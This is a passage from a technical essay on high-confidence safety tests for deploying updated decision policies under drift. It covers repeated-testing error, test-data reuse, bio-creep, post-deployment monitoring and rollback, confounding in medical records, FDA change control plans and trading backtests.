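| Shifty | Group shares stay within stated ranges, and each group behaves as before | The constraint holds with probability at least 1 − α | For any mix within the ranges | Lower accuracy and more refusals |
| Total variation penalty | The shift is at most d | The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α − d | For a new case after the shift | Lower confidence or stricter calibration |
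| InvEvolve | Savings in replay and deployment differ by at most ξ, and the bounds survive the search | No worse than the reference rule, with probability at least 1 − α | In the next period | Rejects small improvements |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Each miss becomes visible afterwards | The share of misses approaches α | In the long run, under any drift | Harm can come before the correction |
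| Conformal policy control | The environment is fixed, and data from a safe policy exist | Expected loss stays within a limit | On average over calibrations | A more cautious policy and discarded proposals |
| Audit | A reliable check is available now | Harm among skipped cases stays within a limit, with probability at least 1 − α | For the cases being audited | Many checks when the shift is large |

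### The limit is also a guess

Shifty, InvEvolve and the total variation penalty all rely on a limit on the shift. That limit is itself a claim about the future, and past records cannot prove that it will hold.

Huang and colleagues estimate ξ in two ways and use the larger value. The first estimate is a high percentile of the past differences between the savings in replay and the savings in the period that followed. The second predicts the mismatch from signs of change such as discounts and holidays. They describe the result as a conservative safety margin rather than a known quantity. Suppose a shop sets ξ to the largest mismatch in 24 past months. If the next month is like the others, the chance of a larger mismatch is 1 in 25, so the failure probability rises from 5% to as much as 9%. If the market changes in a way it never has before, the past mismatches give no bound.

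Even so, a limit is usually a safer guess than a curve, because it allows for many futures instead of one. A slightly wrong limit also tends to have little effect. If d turns out to be 0.05 instead of 0.03, the guarantee in the earlier example falls from 92% to 90%. If the share of healthy app users falls to 45%, below the assumed minimum of 50%, the candidate's advantage shrinks by less than 0.01. By contrast, choosing the wrong one of two curves that fit the records about equally well can reverse the decision.

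A clinic can also check some limits during deployment. Before seeing any outcomes, it can count the patients in each group as they arrive and return to the baseline if the shares leave the stated range. These counts cannot reveal a change in how patients respond to treatment, which Shifty assumes does not happen. This is a serious gap, since Barrainkua and colleagues believe most real shifts combine several kinds of change.

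The limit is easiest to abuse when the user can choose it after seeing the test result. In the walking-app example, someone who wants to deploy the candidate could make it pass by raising the minimum share of healthy users from 40% to 50%. The user should therefore fix the limit before the test. Alternatively, if the confidence bounds for both groups hold simultaneously, the analyst can report the break-even point, which is the lowest share of healthy users at which the candidate passes (47% here). People who know whom the app will enrol next year can then judge whether the share is likely to be at least that high.

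## Repeating the test and monitoring after deployment

The failure probability α covers one decision about one candidate. A clinic or company that regularly updates its system makes many such decisions, and each one adds to the chance of a failure. The records behind each decision also become outdated, so someone has to monitor the new policy's performance and be ready to withdraw it.

### Error over many updates

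Suppose a system goes through twenty independent updates, each with a 5% chance of deploying a policy worse than the baseline. The chance that all twenty are safe is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 64%. The expected number of failures is one, even if the updates are not independent.

The usual remedy is to divide α among the tests. Keeping the total at 5% leaves 0.0025 for each of the twenty. With Hoeffding's inequality, this smaller α exactly doubles the data required for each test, so a margin of 0.02 requires 7,490 episodes instead of 3,745. A t-test requires about 790 instead of 270. If every test uses fresh data, the twenty together require about 150,000 episodes with Hoeffding's inequality and 15,800 with the t-test.

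Users seldom know in advance how many updates they will make. They can run test number t at level α/(t(t + 1)), because these levels never add up to more than α. If α is 5%, the twentieth test runs at about 0.012% and needs three times as much data as a single test at 5%, and the hundredth needs four times as much.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation of the data needed to certify several groups of cases at once. In its example, the permitted error rate is 10%, the true rate is 5%, and the user wants an 80% chance of obtaining each certificate. A single group needs 179 examples, each of 50 groups needs 450, and each of 500 groups needs 600. But if the true error rate is 9%, each of 50 groups needs 13,407. The number of groups tested therefore affects the data requirement much less than how far the true error rate falls below the permitted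 rate.

### Testing again on the same data

Using fresh data for every test is the most rigorous solution, but it requires the most data. Chandak and colleagues consider it ideal, but SPIN reuses episodes from earlier tests because this makes the confidence intervals narrower. They argue that the error from reuse can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming a fixed environment. In their simulations, SPIN failed far less often than the test that ignores drift, which supports that comparison. The simulations do not show how the error from reuse grows with the number of tests.

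Reusing test data causes trouble because even a pass or fail result reveals something about the data. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploits this. The starting model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer altered one irrelevant coefficient at a time and, whenever a change passed, pushed the same coefficient further in that direction. With 100 test cases, 50 proposals and α = 0.1 for every test, at least one inferior model passed in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that the model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025.

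The 75% alone does not show that reusing the test data caused the bad approvals, because fifty uncorrected tests on fresh data would also approve bad models fairly often. The false gain is better evidence, because every approval raised the improvement required of the next candidate by 0.01, and a bad model would rarely pass several such tests on fresh data.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues correct for reuse by telling the developer only whether each candidate passed. The developer can then propose one first candidate, one of two second candidates (depending on the first result), one of four third candidates, and so on. Over T tests, there are 2^T − 1 possible candidates. Dividing α among all of them restores the guarantee, whichever ones the developer proposes.

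For twenty tests there are about a million possible candidates, but the data needed grow only with the logarithm of that number. With Hoeffding's inequality and a margin of 0.02, one reusable set of about 21,100 episodes is enough, a seventh of what twenty fresh sets would take. However, the user needs the whole set before the first test.

Dividing α equally is also wasteful, and Feng, Pennello and colleagues improve on it in three ways. First, when a candidate is approved, they pass its share of α on to later tests. Approving a good candidate is not an error, so its share is still available. Once a bad candidate has been approved, the guarantee of no bad approvals has already failed, and later tests cannot make that failure more likely. Second, they account for the similarity between successive candidates, which tend to pass or fail together. Third, they have the developer write down an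 update plan beforehand, and less correction is needed the closer the real candidates stay to that plan.

They compared these methods for a developer who retrained a model as data arrived, with 800 test cases, 15 tests and an overall α of 0.1. Equal division approved two updates on average, passing on α approved 4.5, and the method with a written plan approved 5.5. The final AUC was 0.75 with equal division and 0.80 with the plan. The methods ranked the same when predicting dangerously low blood pressure from intensive-care records, but the differences were smaller.

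Such a correction might suit SPIN, whose search gets information about the test data only through which policy runs next. However, Feng, Pennello and colleagues assume a fixed test set drawn from one unchanging population, whereas SPIN's test set grows as the environment changes. Even a statistically sound test set can be out of date, for example if it describes patients as they were two years ago.

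### Small losses that add up

Small losses can also accumulate over repeated updates if each new policy only has to be "not much worse" than the last. Suppose the baseline scores 0.60 and the permitted loss ζ is 0.01 per update. Twenty updates that each lose 0.01 bring performance down to 0.40, even if every test correctly finds that its update meets the requirement.

Drug researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied it in diagnostic software whose developer keeps proposing new versions (*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, 2019). They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A new version was acceptable if it improved one measure and lost no more than 0.05 on the other.

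The simulations covered several approval rules, with 50 runs for each setting. The most careful rule compares a new version with every version approved so far and uses an error budget to keep the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps at or below 0.2. The table gives sensitivity at the end of the run for the first two settings and the average over the run for the third.

| Approval rule | Steady decline | Rise and fall | Large improvements |
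|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | useless | 0.711 | 0.790 |
| Test against the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Test against the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| Test against all approved versions, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |

In the steady decline, each proposed update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, with the measures switching roles each time, so every two updates left both 0.0125 lower. When proposals were tested against the latest version, about nine updates passed and sensitivity fell from 0.79 to 0.72. Every rule that compared proposals with the first version stopped the decline early.

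Comparing proposals only with the first version stops the system from falling below its starting point but does not protect later gains. In the second setting, proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved. Because the first version was poor, almost any proposal could beat it, and the rule approved over 40 versions, including many that were worse than the one they replaced.

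The most careful rule avoided both problems but was slower to adopt large improvements, so its average sensitivity was about 0.02 to 0.04 lower than that of the less careful rules. Its protection is also not permanent, since it allows up to 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 steps, or two in 150. Feng, Emerson and Simon concede that controlling the error indefinitely would sacrifice much of the improvement. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

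Even the careful rule can fail under drift. When the performance of all versions rose and fell together, their ranking stayed the same and the rule still worked. But when a proposed version was at its best while the approved one was at its worst, the rule approved versions that were only temporarily better, and sensitivity ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for software that was never updated.

### When the old baseline is no longer safe

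A fixed reference is useful only while its performance remains acceptable. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, followed models that nobody updated. One predicted deaths in intensive care, and its average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years, at times exceeding Feng's limit of 0.10. Another predicted star ratings from the text of online reviews, and its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars, against a limit of 1. A candidate model with an error of 1.10 stars would then beat the reference but still exceed the limit.

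An absolute floor rejects such a candidate, but it also rejects the old baseline, so the user has nothing safe to return to. Feng's method adds the option of making no prediction, which carries a fixed, known penalty. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving nearly everything to always abstaining, and shifts weight towards those with the lowest recent losses. If the drift stays within a known limit, the expected average loss cannot exceed the penalty for abstaining by more than a chosen margin. The guarantee was loose in Feng's simulations, where that margin was 60% of the penalty.

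On the intensive-care records, approving every retrained model gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while Feng's method gave about 0.08. Feng considers approving every model too risky to use on its own, and the protection from Feng's method seems worth the slightly higher loss.

A doctor can decide without a prediction, so a prediction model can abstain. Abstaining doesn't really work the same way for an insulin rule, because somebody still has to choose the dose. If the doctor takes over, patients face whatever harm the doctor's own dosing now causes. The fallback therefore needs regular checks as well, preferably before anyone has to rely on it.

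A user can combine the remedies by requiring each candidate to beat both the original baseline and the policy now in use, and to meet an absolute floor. Each requirement can be tested at the full α, because a candidate that violates one can be accepted only if it passes that requirement's test by chance. Combining the requirements means more candidates are refused. SPIN returns to its original baseline whenever a test fails, which limits creep but leaves it vulnerable when that baseline gets worse.

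### Watching a policy after deployment

Once a candidate policy is running, analysts can estimate its performance directly from its own returns, without importance weights or a forecast. However, they usually check these results repeatedly, and an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for one look at a time chosen beforehand. If an analyst checks at ten evenly spaced times, the probability that the interval excludes the true value at least once is about 19%. With unlimited checking, this is certain to happen eventually.

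A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true value. The analyst can therefore check the results after every episode and stop whenever they seem clear. The simplest construction divides α among the looks, giving look t α/(t(t + 1)) as before. For returns between 0 and 1 and α = 0.05, the one-sided Hoeffding margin after 1,000 days is then 0.092, compared with 0.039 for a single planned look. Better constructions are narrower because they take into account that consecutive looks share nearly all their data.

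Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turned confidence sequences into an alarm. They argue that a monitor should ignore changes that do no harm, such as a shift in the mix of patients that leaves a model as accurate as before. Their test therefore tracks the loss itself (for a policy, this could be 1 minus the return) and raises an alarm when

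Lₜ > U + ε

Here U is an upper bound on the average loss before deployment, ε is the largest increase the user will tolerate, and Lₜ is a lower confidence sequence for the average loss since deployment. If each bound has a failure probability of α/2, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, even if the monitor runs forever. A user can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit to avoid comparing losses with an outdated baseline.

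The method requires bounded losses and independent observations. It needs no assumption about the form of the drift because it describes only what has already happened.

Unlike in a safety test, α here limits the chance of a false alarm, and nothing limits the chance of missing a real harm. A more cautious monitor would keep the new policy only while an upper bound on its loss stays below the allowed limit. It would also withdraw many good policies, especially in the first weeks, when the bound is loose.

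### Why alarms come late

An average over the whole deployment reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose a policy has a loss of 0.40 for 1,000 days, the loss then jumps to 0.50, and the user tolerates 0.45. Even without noise, the average exceeds 0.45 only after another 1,000 days. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any test raises one. The guarantee then usually concerns the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that larger increases in loss have a shorter expected detection delay.

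Smaller harms therefore take longer to detect and can do more damage before then. By the t-test calculation used earlier, a fall of 0.10 in the average daily return takes about 11 days to distinguish from noise, and a fall of 0.02 takes about 270. Over those periods, the larger fall reduces total return by about 1.1 and the smaller one by about 5.4, roughly five times as much.

Missing outcomes add to the delay, because checking whether a decision was right can be slow or expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to predict the unchecked outcomes. The monitor averages the losses implied by these predictions, then corrects the average by comparing true and predicted losses in cases with known outcomes. This correction removes the bias no matter how poor the predictions are,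 so the limit on false alarms still holds.

Suppose there are 50 checked and 1,000 unchecked cases, and losses have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over the checked cases alone has a standard error of 0.071. If the differences between guessed and actual losses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.032. The confidence sequence loses part of this gain because it must allow for the wider range of values that the combined estimates can take. If the guesses are poor, the combined estimate may be no better than the average over the checked cases.

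Priye and colleagues measured how often a monitor detects a small change soon enough. Their system sorts users' requests by intent and answers only when its confidence is high enough. They simulated a conditional shift, in which the requests stayed the same but some confident, correct answers became wrong. The monitor checked two signals at 40 points and obtained true labels for 5% of the traffic. When the shift affected 2.5% of cases, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

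This result comes from one monitor on one data set. The monitor divided its error allowance among all its checks, so a confidence sequence might have done better. But no monitor could have detected this shift without true labels, for the same reason that counting the patients in each group cannot reveal a change in how they respond to treatment.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

Rolling back to the earlier policy stops further exposure to the new one. Rollback works best when the alarm comes early, each bad decision does little lasting harm, and the earlier policy still performs well. It cannot undo harm done before the alarm, so the longer detection takes, the more harm remains.

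Returning to the baseline also does not restore the earlier environment. In the robot example, each day of running lowers all later returns by 1%. If the candidate runs every day for 30 days, the baseline would earn about 6.0 a day afterward, instead of the 8.0 it would earn if it had stayed in use. The worn robot still earns 7.4 a day by running, so a monitor that compares the two policies under present conditions would rate the candidate higher, even though the candidate caused the damage, and would never trigger a switch back.

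People can change in a similar way. Feng notes that clinicians may come to trust or distrust a program and change their decisions accordingly. If a hospital withdraws a program that its doctors have relied on for a year, they may not immediately go back to working as they did before, so the baseline's old record may no longer describe how they work.

Recalibrating the current system is sometimes an alternative to rollback, but the system can end up answering far fewer requests. After a 5% conditional shift, Priye and colleagues used new labels to bring the precision of the answers back to 0.913, but the system then answered only about half of the requests. After a 10% shift, it could not certify any answers.

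A user can prepare for rollback by keeping a small, randomly chosen share of cases on the baseline after the switch. The user can then see whether the baseline's performance has declined before having to rely on it again. Comparing the two groups also helps distinguish a fault in the new policy from a change that affects both policies equally. If the policy itself causes the drift, the two groups must run in separate environments. For example, comparing how two policies affect a robot's motors requires running each policy on a different robot.

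## Where the guarantees weaken in medicine

Many examples used to explain safety tests are medical, including SPIN's diabetes simulation and the 2019 insulin experiment. Both used simulated patients, and the probability of every dose was known. Hospital records rarely include those probabilities, and they also make most of the guarantee's other assumptions harder to justify.

### What doctors knew and did not write down

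When doctors made the decisions, an analyst has to estimate the action probabilities. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured how errors in these estimates affect confidence intervals. In a simulated stock-control problem with 20 decisions per episode, the behaviour policy gave each of eleven actions the same probability, about 0.091. With the correct probabilities, one of their methods produced 95% intervals that contained the true value in 96% of 50 trials. Coverage fell to 90% when the estimates for ten of the actions were off by 0.01, and to 72% when they were off by 0.03. Errors of 0.03 seem quite possible for treatments that doctors seldom use, although Mandyam and colleagues call an error of that size very large.

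Better estimates do not help if doctors acted on something that the records omit. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the records do not show which ones. Doctors give a strong drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and a weak drug to everyone else. The strong drug raises survival from 0.50 to 0.55 in severe cases and from 0.90 to 0.95 in mild ones. A candidate policy that always gives the weak drug would have a survival rate of 0.70, below the doctors' 0.725. But most of the patients who received the weak drug had mild illness, so 82% of the weak-drug group survived, and importance weighting estimates the candidate's survival rate at 0.82. With more records, the confidence interval narrows around this wrong value, and the candidate becomes almost certain to pass the safety test.

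Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found a related error in a study that recorded stroke severity. Rhee trained policies to choose anti-clotting drugs for 44,894 stroke patients from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. The reward depended mainly on the patient's disability after three months, which depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. Sicker patients also tended to receive more intensive treatment, so an analysis can mistake the effect of severity for an effect of treatment.

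With one version of the reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, a gain that chance would very rarely produce (p = 0.0002). Rhee then rewarded only the difference between each patient's outcome and the outcome a model predicted from the patient's condition before treatment. The gain fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.29). A standard check had suggested that only a very strong unrecorded cause could account for the original gain, but it does not detect faults in the reward.

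Rhee estimates that the adjustment can also remove about a quarter of the real benefit. That loss alone would still have left a gain of about 0.0074, so it explains only part of the fall. The study covers one registry and does not rule out better treatment rules, but it shows that a candidate could pass a safety test on the original reward without being any better for patients.

### Long treatments use up the records

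The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision as the importance-weighted records. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

In the two-dose example, the behaviour policy gives the high dose with probability 0.2 and the candidate gives it with probability 0.6. The average squared weight of one decision is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. The effective sample size is approximately the number of records divided by this average, so each additional decision halves it. A more cautious candidate that gives the high dose with probability 0.3 has an average squared weight of 1.06.

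| Decisions per patient | Effective sample from 1,000 patients, high dose 60% of the time | Effective sample from 1,000 patients, high dose 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 941 |
| 5 | 31 | 739 |
| 10 | 1 | 545 |
| 20 | 1 | 297 |

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a hard case because doctors adjust fluids and drugs every few hours. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 2,531 intensive-care admissions had an effective sample size of 3.33. If 80% of patients survive, a survival rate estimated from an effective sample that small has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

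The effective sample can be small even when treatment is short. Treatment in Rhee's stroke study had only two decision points, but the effective sample was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients. Doctors gave one type of treatment to 59% of patients and another to fewer than 2%, so a policy that favours rare choices matches very few records.

Rhee therefore used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a model to predict the total reward that a policy would earn from each state. This method avoids importance weights, but its accuracy depends on the model, so it lacks the coverage guarantee of a safety test. It is still much better than trusting the values that a learning algorithm predicts for its own policy. Across about 450 training runs, the algorithm's predicted gain was 5 to 131 times the fitted estimate.

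Another approach keeps the candidate policy close to what doctors already do. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) turns each fixed recommendation into a mixture, in which the policy follows the recommendation with probability 1 − ε and draws a treatment from the estimated behaviour of doctors with probability ε. The researchers then shortlist policies that no other candidate beats on both estimated value and effective sample size. This seems sensible, but the estimated value applies only to the mixture, so a hospital that always followed the recommendation would be using a policy that nobody had evaluated.

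Making fewer decisions also helps. Over 48 hours, a policy that acts every eight hours instead of every four makes six decisions instead of twelve. For the first candidate in the table, this raises the share of records kept from about one in 4,000 to one in 64. However, the policy responds more slowly when a patient's condition changes.

The 2026 sepsis paper reports each policy's effective sample size, how often it capped the weights, and how many weights were extreme. Any claim that a policy beats doctors should include these figures, because without them readers can't tell an estimate based on three patients from one based on 3,000. The paper also cautions that its values estimate a chosen outcome score, not treatment effects or changes in mortality.

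### Sudden changes and late outcomes

SPIN assumes performance follows a smooth curve, but medical practice often changes abruptly. In 2018, new South Korean guidelines standardised the use of anti-clotting drugs after a stroke. Rhee's main analysis therefore includes only patients admitted after the change, leaving out about two thirds of the registry's 129,033 patients.

A trend fitted across a change in how outcomes are recorded can be badly wrong. Suppose a hospital adopts a broader definition of recovery on day 200 of a 300-day record, and the candidate policy's recorded recovery rate jumps from 0.60 to 0.70 and stays there. A straight line fitted to the whole record forecasts 0.74 for day 400. If the baseline policy's rate jumps by the same amount, the two errors cancel in the comparison, but they don't if the new definition adds more recoveries among patients who receive the candidate's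 preferred drug than among other patients.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis-warning model made by the software company Epic. The Covid-19 pandemic had suddenly changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the model was raising false alarms, as doctors later reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model only issued warnings, but a treatment policy trained on records from before the pandemic would have faced the same change, which no one could have predicted from trends in those records.

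Outcomes in medicine can take months or years to arrive, so every forecast has to reach further ahead. With three years of records and outcomes that take a year to observe, a straight-line forecast has about three times the standard error of a plain average, compared with twice if outcomes were immediate. The delay also slows monitoring, since a clinic that starts 100 patients a month on a new policy will have started 1,200 before the first one-year outcome arrives.

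Some outcomes are never recorded, and the reason may be related to the patient's health. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) develops a method for this kind of missing data and applies it to sepsis patients over the 48 hours after onset. The application excludes patients who died during that time and focuses on those whose records ended early because they went home. Its estimates therefore do not cover early deaths, the outcome doctors would most want a new policy to prevent.

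### A policy that is safe for one patient

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether policies that are safe for one patient are also safe for others. It covers eight learning algorithms designed to respect safety limits. The simulated patients were children, adolescents or adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 diabetes without one. Each algorithm learned a policy from one patient in each group, and the researchers then tried that policy, unchanged, on the nine others.

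The main measures were *time in range*, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a risk index that penalises dangerous lows and highs. The policies were meant to respect limits such as a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on average on the training patients, but none met either on the unseen patients. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for those seven, while the eighth had less than 40% even on the training patients.

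These results concern differences between patients, not drift over time. The algorithms only tried to keep average cost under a limit during training and had no test on separate data, so the results don't show a safety test failing. Learning from a single patient is also unusually hard, and training on a varied group would probably narrow the gap. But if all the records used in a safety test come from one patient, its guarantee also covers only that patient.

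Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that checks each decision as the policy runs. A model predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each of the most likely combinations of insulin dose and meal. The filter makes a combination less likely if the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. The table shows how many percentage points the filter added to time in range for PPO-Lag and CPO, two of the stronger algorithms.

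| Algorithm | Type 1 with pump | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |

The 13- to 14-point gains that the paper highlights are therefore for one type of diabetes. For type 2 patients without a pump, the filter made glucose levels more variable under three of the algorithms, including PPO-Lag. A simpler filter with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised it again.

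The filter's guarantee depends on assumptions about its model's error. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the probability of the model overestimating glucose by more than a margin ε is at most α, an action that the filter permits will keep glucose above 70 mg/dL with probability at least 1 − α. They use a margin of 10 mg/dL, about twice the model's typical error in the simulator, but do not establish what α this gives for real patients. The theorem does not cover the whole filter, because the filter makes risky actions less likely without ruling them out and suspends its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Even if the theorem covered the whole filter, α = 0.05 would allow glucose to fall to 70 mg/dL or below in about four of the 84 two-hour periods in a week.

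Differences between patients matter within a single guarantee too. If a new policy improves the outcome score by 0.03 for 90% of patients and lowers it by 0.10 for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.017 and the policy can pass. Rhee's analysis suggests that differences between groups can be large, since the estimated effect of treatment varied by a factor of 4.6 with the severity of the stroke. (Rhee treats this as a hypothesis for a trial.)

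A hospital can test each group separately if it knows in advance which groups to test. But if a t-test needs 270 records from a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the hospital has to collect about 2,700 records in total. Tests on other people's records can't predict that a particular patient will react unusually.

### How the FDA controls updates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including many that are software. A manufacturer generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. To avoid repeated reviews, the manufacturer can describe future changes in a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA approves together with the device.

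The guidance now in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It recommends that a plan contain three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA's December 2024 version has the same three parts and explains how a plan works:

1. The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes and sets the criteria that each must meet.
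2. It tests each change on data that played no part in training, generally from different sites, and representative of the people who will use the device.
3. If the change is in the plan and meets the criteria, the manufacturer documents it and releases it without a new review.
4. If the change is not in the plan, or the manufacturer does not follow the agreed methods, it will probably need a new review first.

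The guidance is not legally binding, but under the law behind it, a device that departs from its approved plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August version also sets out when a change still requires a new submission.

The procedure is much like a statistical safety test. Both set the criteria before anyone sees the results, keep the test data separate and leave the existing version in place if the new one fails. Listing the changes in advance also resembles the written update plan that Feng, Pennello and colleagues found made repeated testing more efficient. The FDA's preference for data from other sites is stricter than most safety tests, which split one set of records at random. Testing on such data would have exposed the weakness that Kwon and colleagues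 found in policies trained on one patient.

Unlike a high-confidence guarantee, the FDA's standard of proof has no fixed failure probability. It requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, as judged by the agency's reviewers. A manufacturer could write a test with α = 0.05 into its plan and divide α among a series of updates, but the general standard does not specify either. The FDA also weighs benefits and risks that a single return may leave out, such as whether users will understand that the device has changed.

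Plans offer partial protection against bio-creep, the slow decline in performance over repeated updates. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. However, the changed version can become the point of comparison once it has passed a later review.

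A plan still needs an assumption about the future, because its test data can go out of date. The FDA published separate draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their use. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising this guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Other countries may adopt similar plans, since an international forum of regulators has agreed on principles for them (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

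### The case for testing anyway

Hospitals will revise their treatment rules even when their records are flawed, and an imperfect test may be better than none. With an effective sample of three patients, a valid confidence interval is so wide that hardly any new rule can pass, and the hospital rightly keeps its current one. The test doesn't offer this protection when the records omit reasons for treatment or the reward is misleading, because those errors can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

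A hospital can also have software choose at random between doses that doctors consider equally acceptable, so that no unrecorded reason can influence the choice. The resulting records are useful only for candidate policies that stay within those doses, but many worthwhile improvements may meet that condition.

Simulated data might make up for some of the shortage. To estimate a policy's average performance over all patients, Mandyam and colleagues train a model on half of the records and use it to simulate treatment histories under that policy. They average the simulated returns, then use the other half of the records to correct the result, adding the average difference between the importance-weighted real returns and the simulated returns for patients who start in the same condition. They then swap the halves, repeat the process, and average the two estimates. As the amount of data grows,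 the correction removes the model's bias, so the confidence interval's coverage approaches the stated level even if the model is poor.

In a sepsis simulator, the intervals were about a fifth narrower than the best ones from importance sampling alone, but on real hospital records of potassium treatment they were no narrower. There, the 95% interval ran from 0.29 to 1.48 around a true value of 0.746, so wide that it could support almost no decision. When the researchers added simulated histories to the real ones without a correction, the interval was only 0.008 wide but did not contain the true value.

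Mandyam and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the poor quality of the simulated histories. The formula may also be partly responsible. It still multiplies each real return in full by its weight, so even a better model would leave most of the resulting noise in place. The regression-assisted estimator described earlier avoids this by applying the weights only to the model's errors.

The second method is closer to what a doctor needs, because it gives an interval for patients who start in a particular condition. In one potassium example, the interval ran from 0.98 to 1.10 around a true value of 1, and over 50 repetitions such intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. But the "true" values are the average results of patients who received higher doses. Those patients may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the intervals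 would hold for the patients who received lower doses.

For now, such tests may be most realistic as a way to decide which policies to try in a clinical trial. In a trial, software can record every probability and the candidate can produce its own data. Rhee proposes something similar, using the stroke records to identify a group of patients for a randomised trial. In all the medical experiments with safety tests described so far, the patients were simulated or the treatment was already over. None of those tests decided whether a policy would be used with real patients, though a hospital or manufacturer may have used a test that way without publishing the result.

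## Where the guarantees weaken in finance

Financial firms automate many decisions, and their programs can record the probability of each action they take, which avoids some of the problems of hospital records. Other premises of the guarantee fail instead, depending on the decision. A trader has only one market history, broken by sudden crises. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An advertiser who bids in online auctions has plenty of data and quick feedback, and comes closest to meeting the premises.

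### Trading on a single history

A small trader's orders barely affect prices, so an analyst can test any trading rule without importance weights by replaying it on recorded prices and calculating what it would have earned. The accuracy of this replay, called a *backtest*, depends on the price records. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) points out that archives usually store prices at fixed intervals, which may not match the moments when a live system would have traded.

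The harder problem is that there is only one market history, and everyone shares it. If each episode is a trading day, the 3,745 episodes in the earlier Hoeffding example would take almost 15 years to collect. Volatility comes in clusters, with long calm periods and short turbulent ones, so those 15 years may contain only two or three crises from which to estimate how a strategy performs in one. Returns (here, percentage gains and losses) also have heavy tails, so extreme days are far more common than under a normal distribution. A t-test on a record without a crash will understate the risk of one. Fitting a trend doesn't help much, because a crash need not follow from the trend before it.

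Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from n years of data has a standard error of about 1/√n. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 therefore needs about eleven years of fresh data before the result stands two standard errors above zero (Gencay, 2026, *What survives honest evaluation?*), and few people would expect a market to stay the same for that long.

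Large orders break another premise because they move prices. Gencay's backtests charge a cost that grows with the square root of the order's share of the day's trading volume. Suppose a trade gains 0.08% before this cost, and the cost is 1% times that square root. An order for 0.01% of the day's volume costs 0.01% and leaves a profit of 0.07%, while an order for 1% of the volume costs 0.10% and loses 0.02%. A trial run with small orders would pass the test without revealing the loss on large ones.

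Other traders may also notice the pattern and trade ahead of it, so using the strategy gradually destroys the opportunity it was built on. This is active drift, which OPEN was designed for. But OPEN gives no confidence interval, and a market's response to a large trader may not follow the fixed pattern OPEN assumes.

### How choosing the best backtest inflates its result

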